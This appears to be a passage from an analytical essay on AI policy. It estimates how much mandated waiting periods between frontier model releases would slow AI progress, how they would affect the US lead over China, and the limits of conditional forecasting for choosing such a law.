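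In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wanted capabilities to advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up, and hoped to gain an extra year or two. In the model, each day of waiting gains about 2.6 days if the wait lasts 14 days, and about 2.1 if it lasts 60. At the 60-day rate, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months, and probably longer because the gain per day falls as the wait grows.

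The effect also depends on how many new models are still to come. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude will be needed once AI begins to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and six waits of 60 days total 360 days. The model's 126 days is about a third of the 360-day total. To choose between such estimates, regulators would need to forecast the number of generations and how much less useful the older model is for research.

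A second forecast concerns the US lead over China. Parekh reports Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If only US companies waited, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up 30% to 80% of that lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable.

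These are conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if a government takes a certain action. Alexander argues that policy needs these forecasts most, but they are harder to make and check. AI forecasting systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. A conditional forecast can also make a cause look like an effect. Governments are more likely to impose a long wait when AI is advancing fast, so long waits could coincide with fast progress even if they slow it down.

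Passing the law would also take time, whereas Lifland generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI research becomes fully automated in 2027 above 50%. If passing the law takes a year and being late is again four times as bad as being early, even a government that halved this probability would be above the 20% limit and should start on the law now. Anthropic's 14-day wait can begin sooner because it needs no legislation, but it binds only Anthropic.
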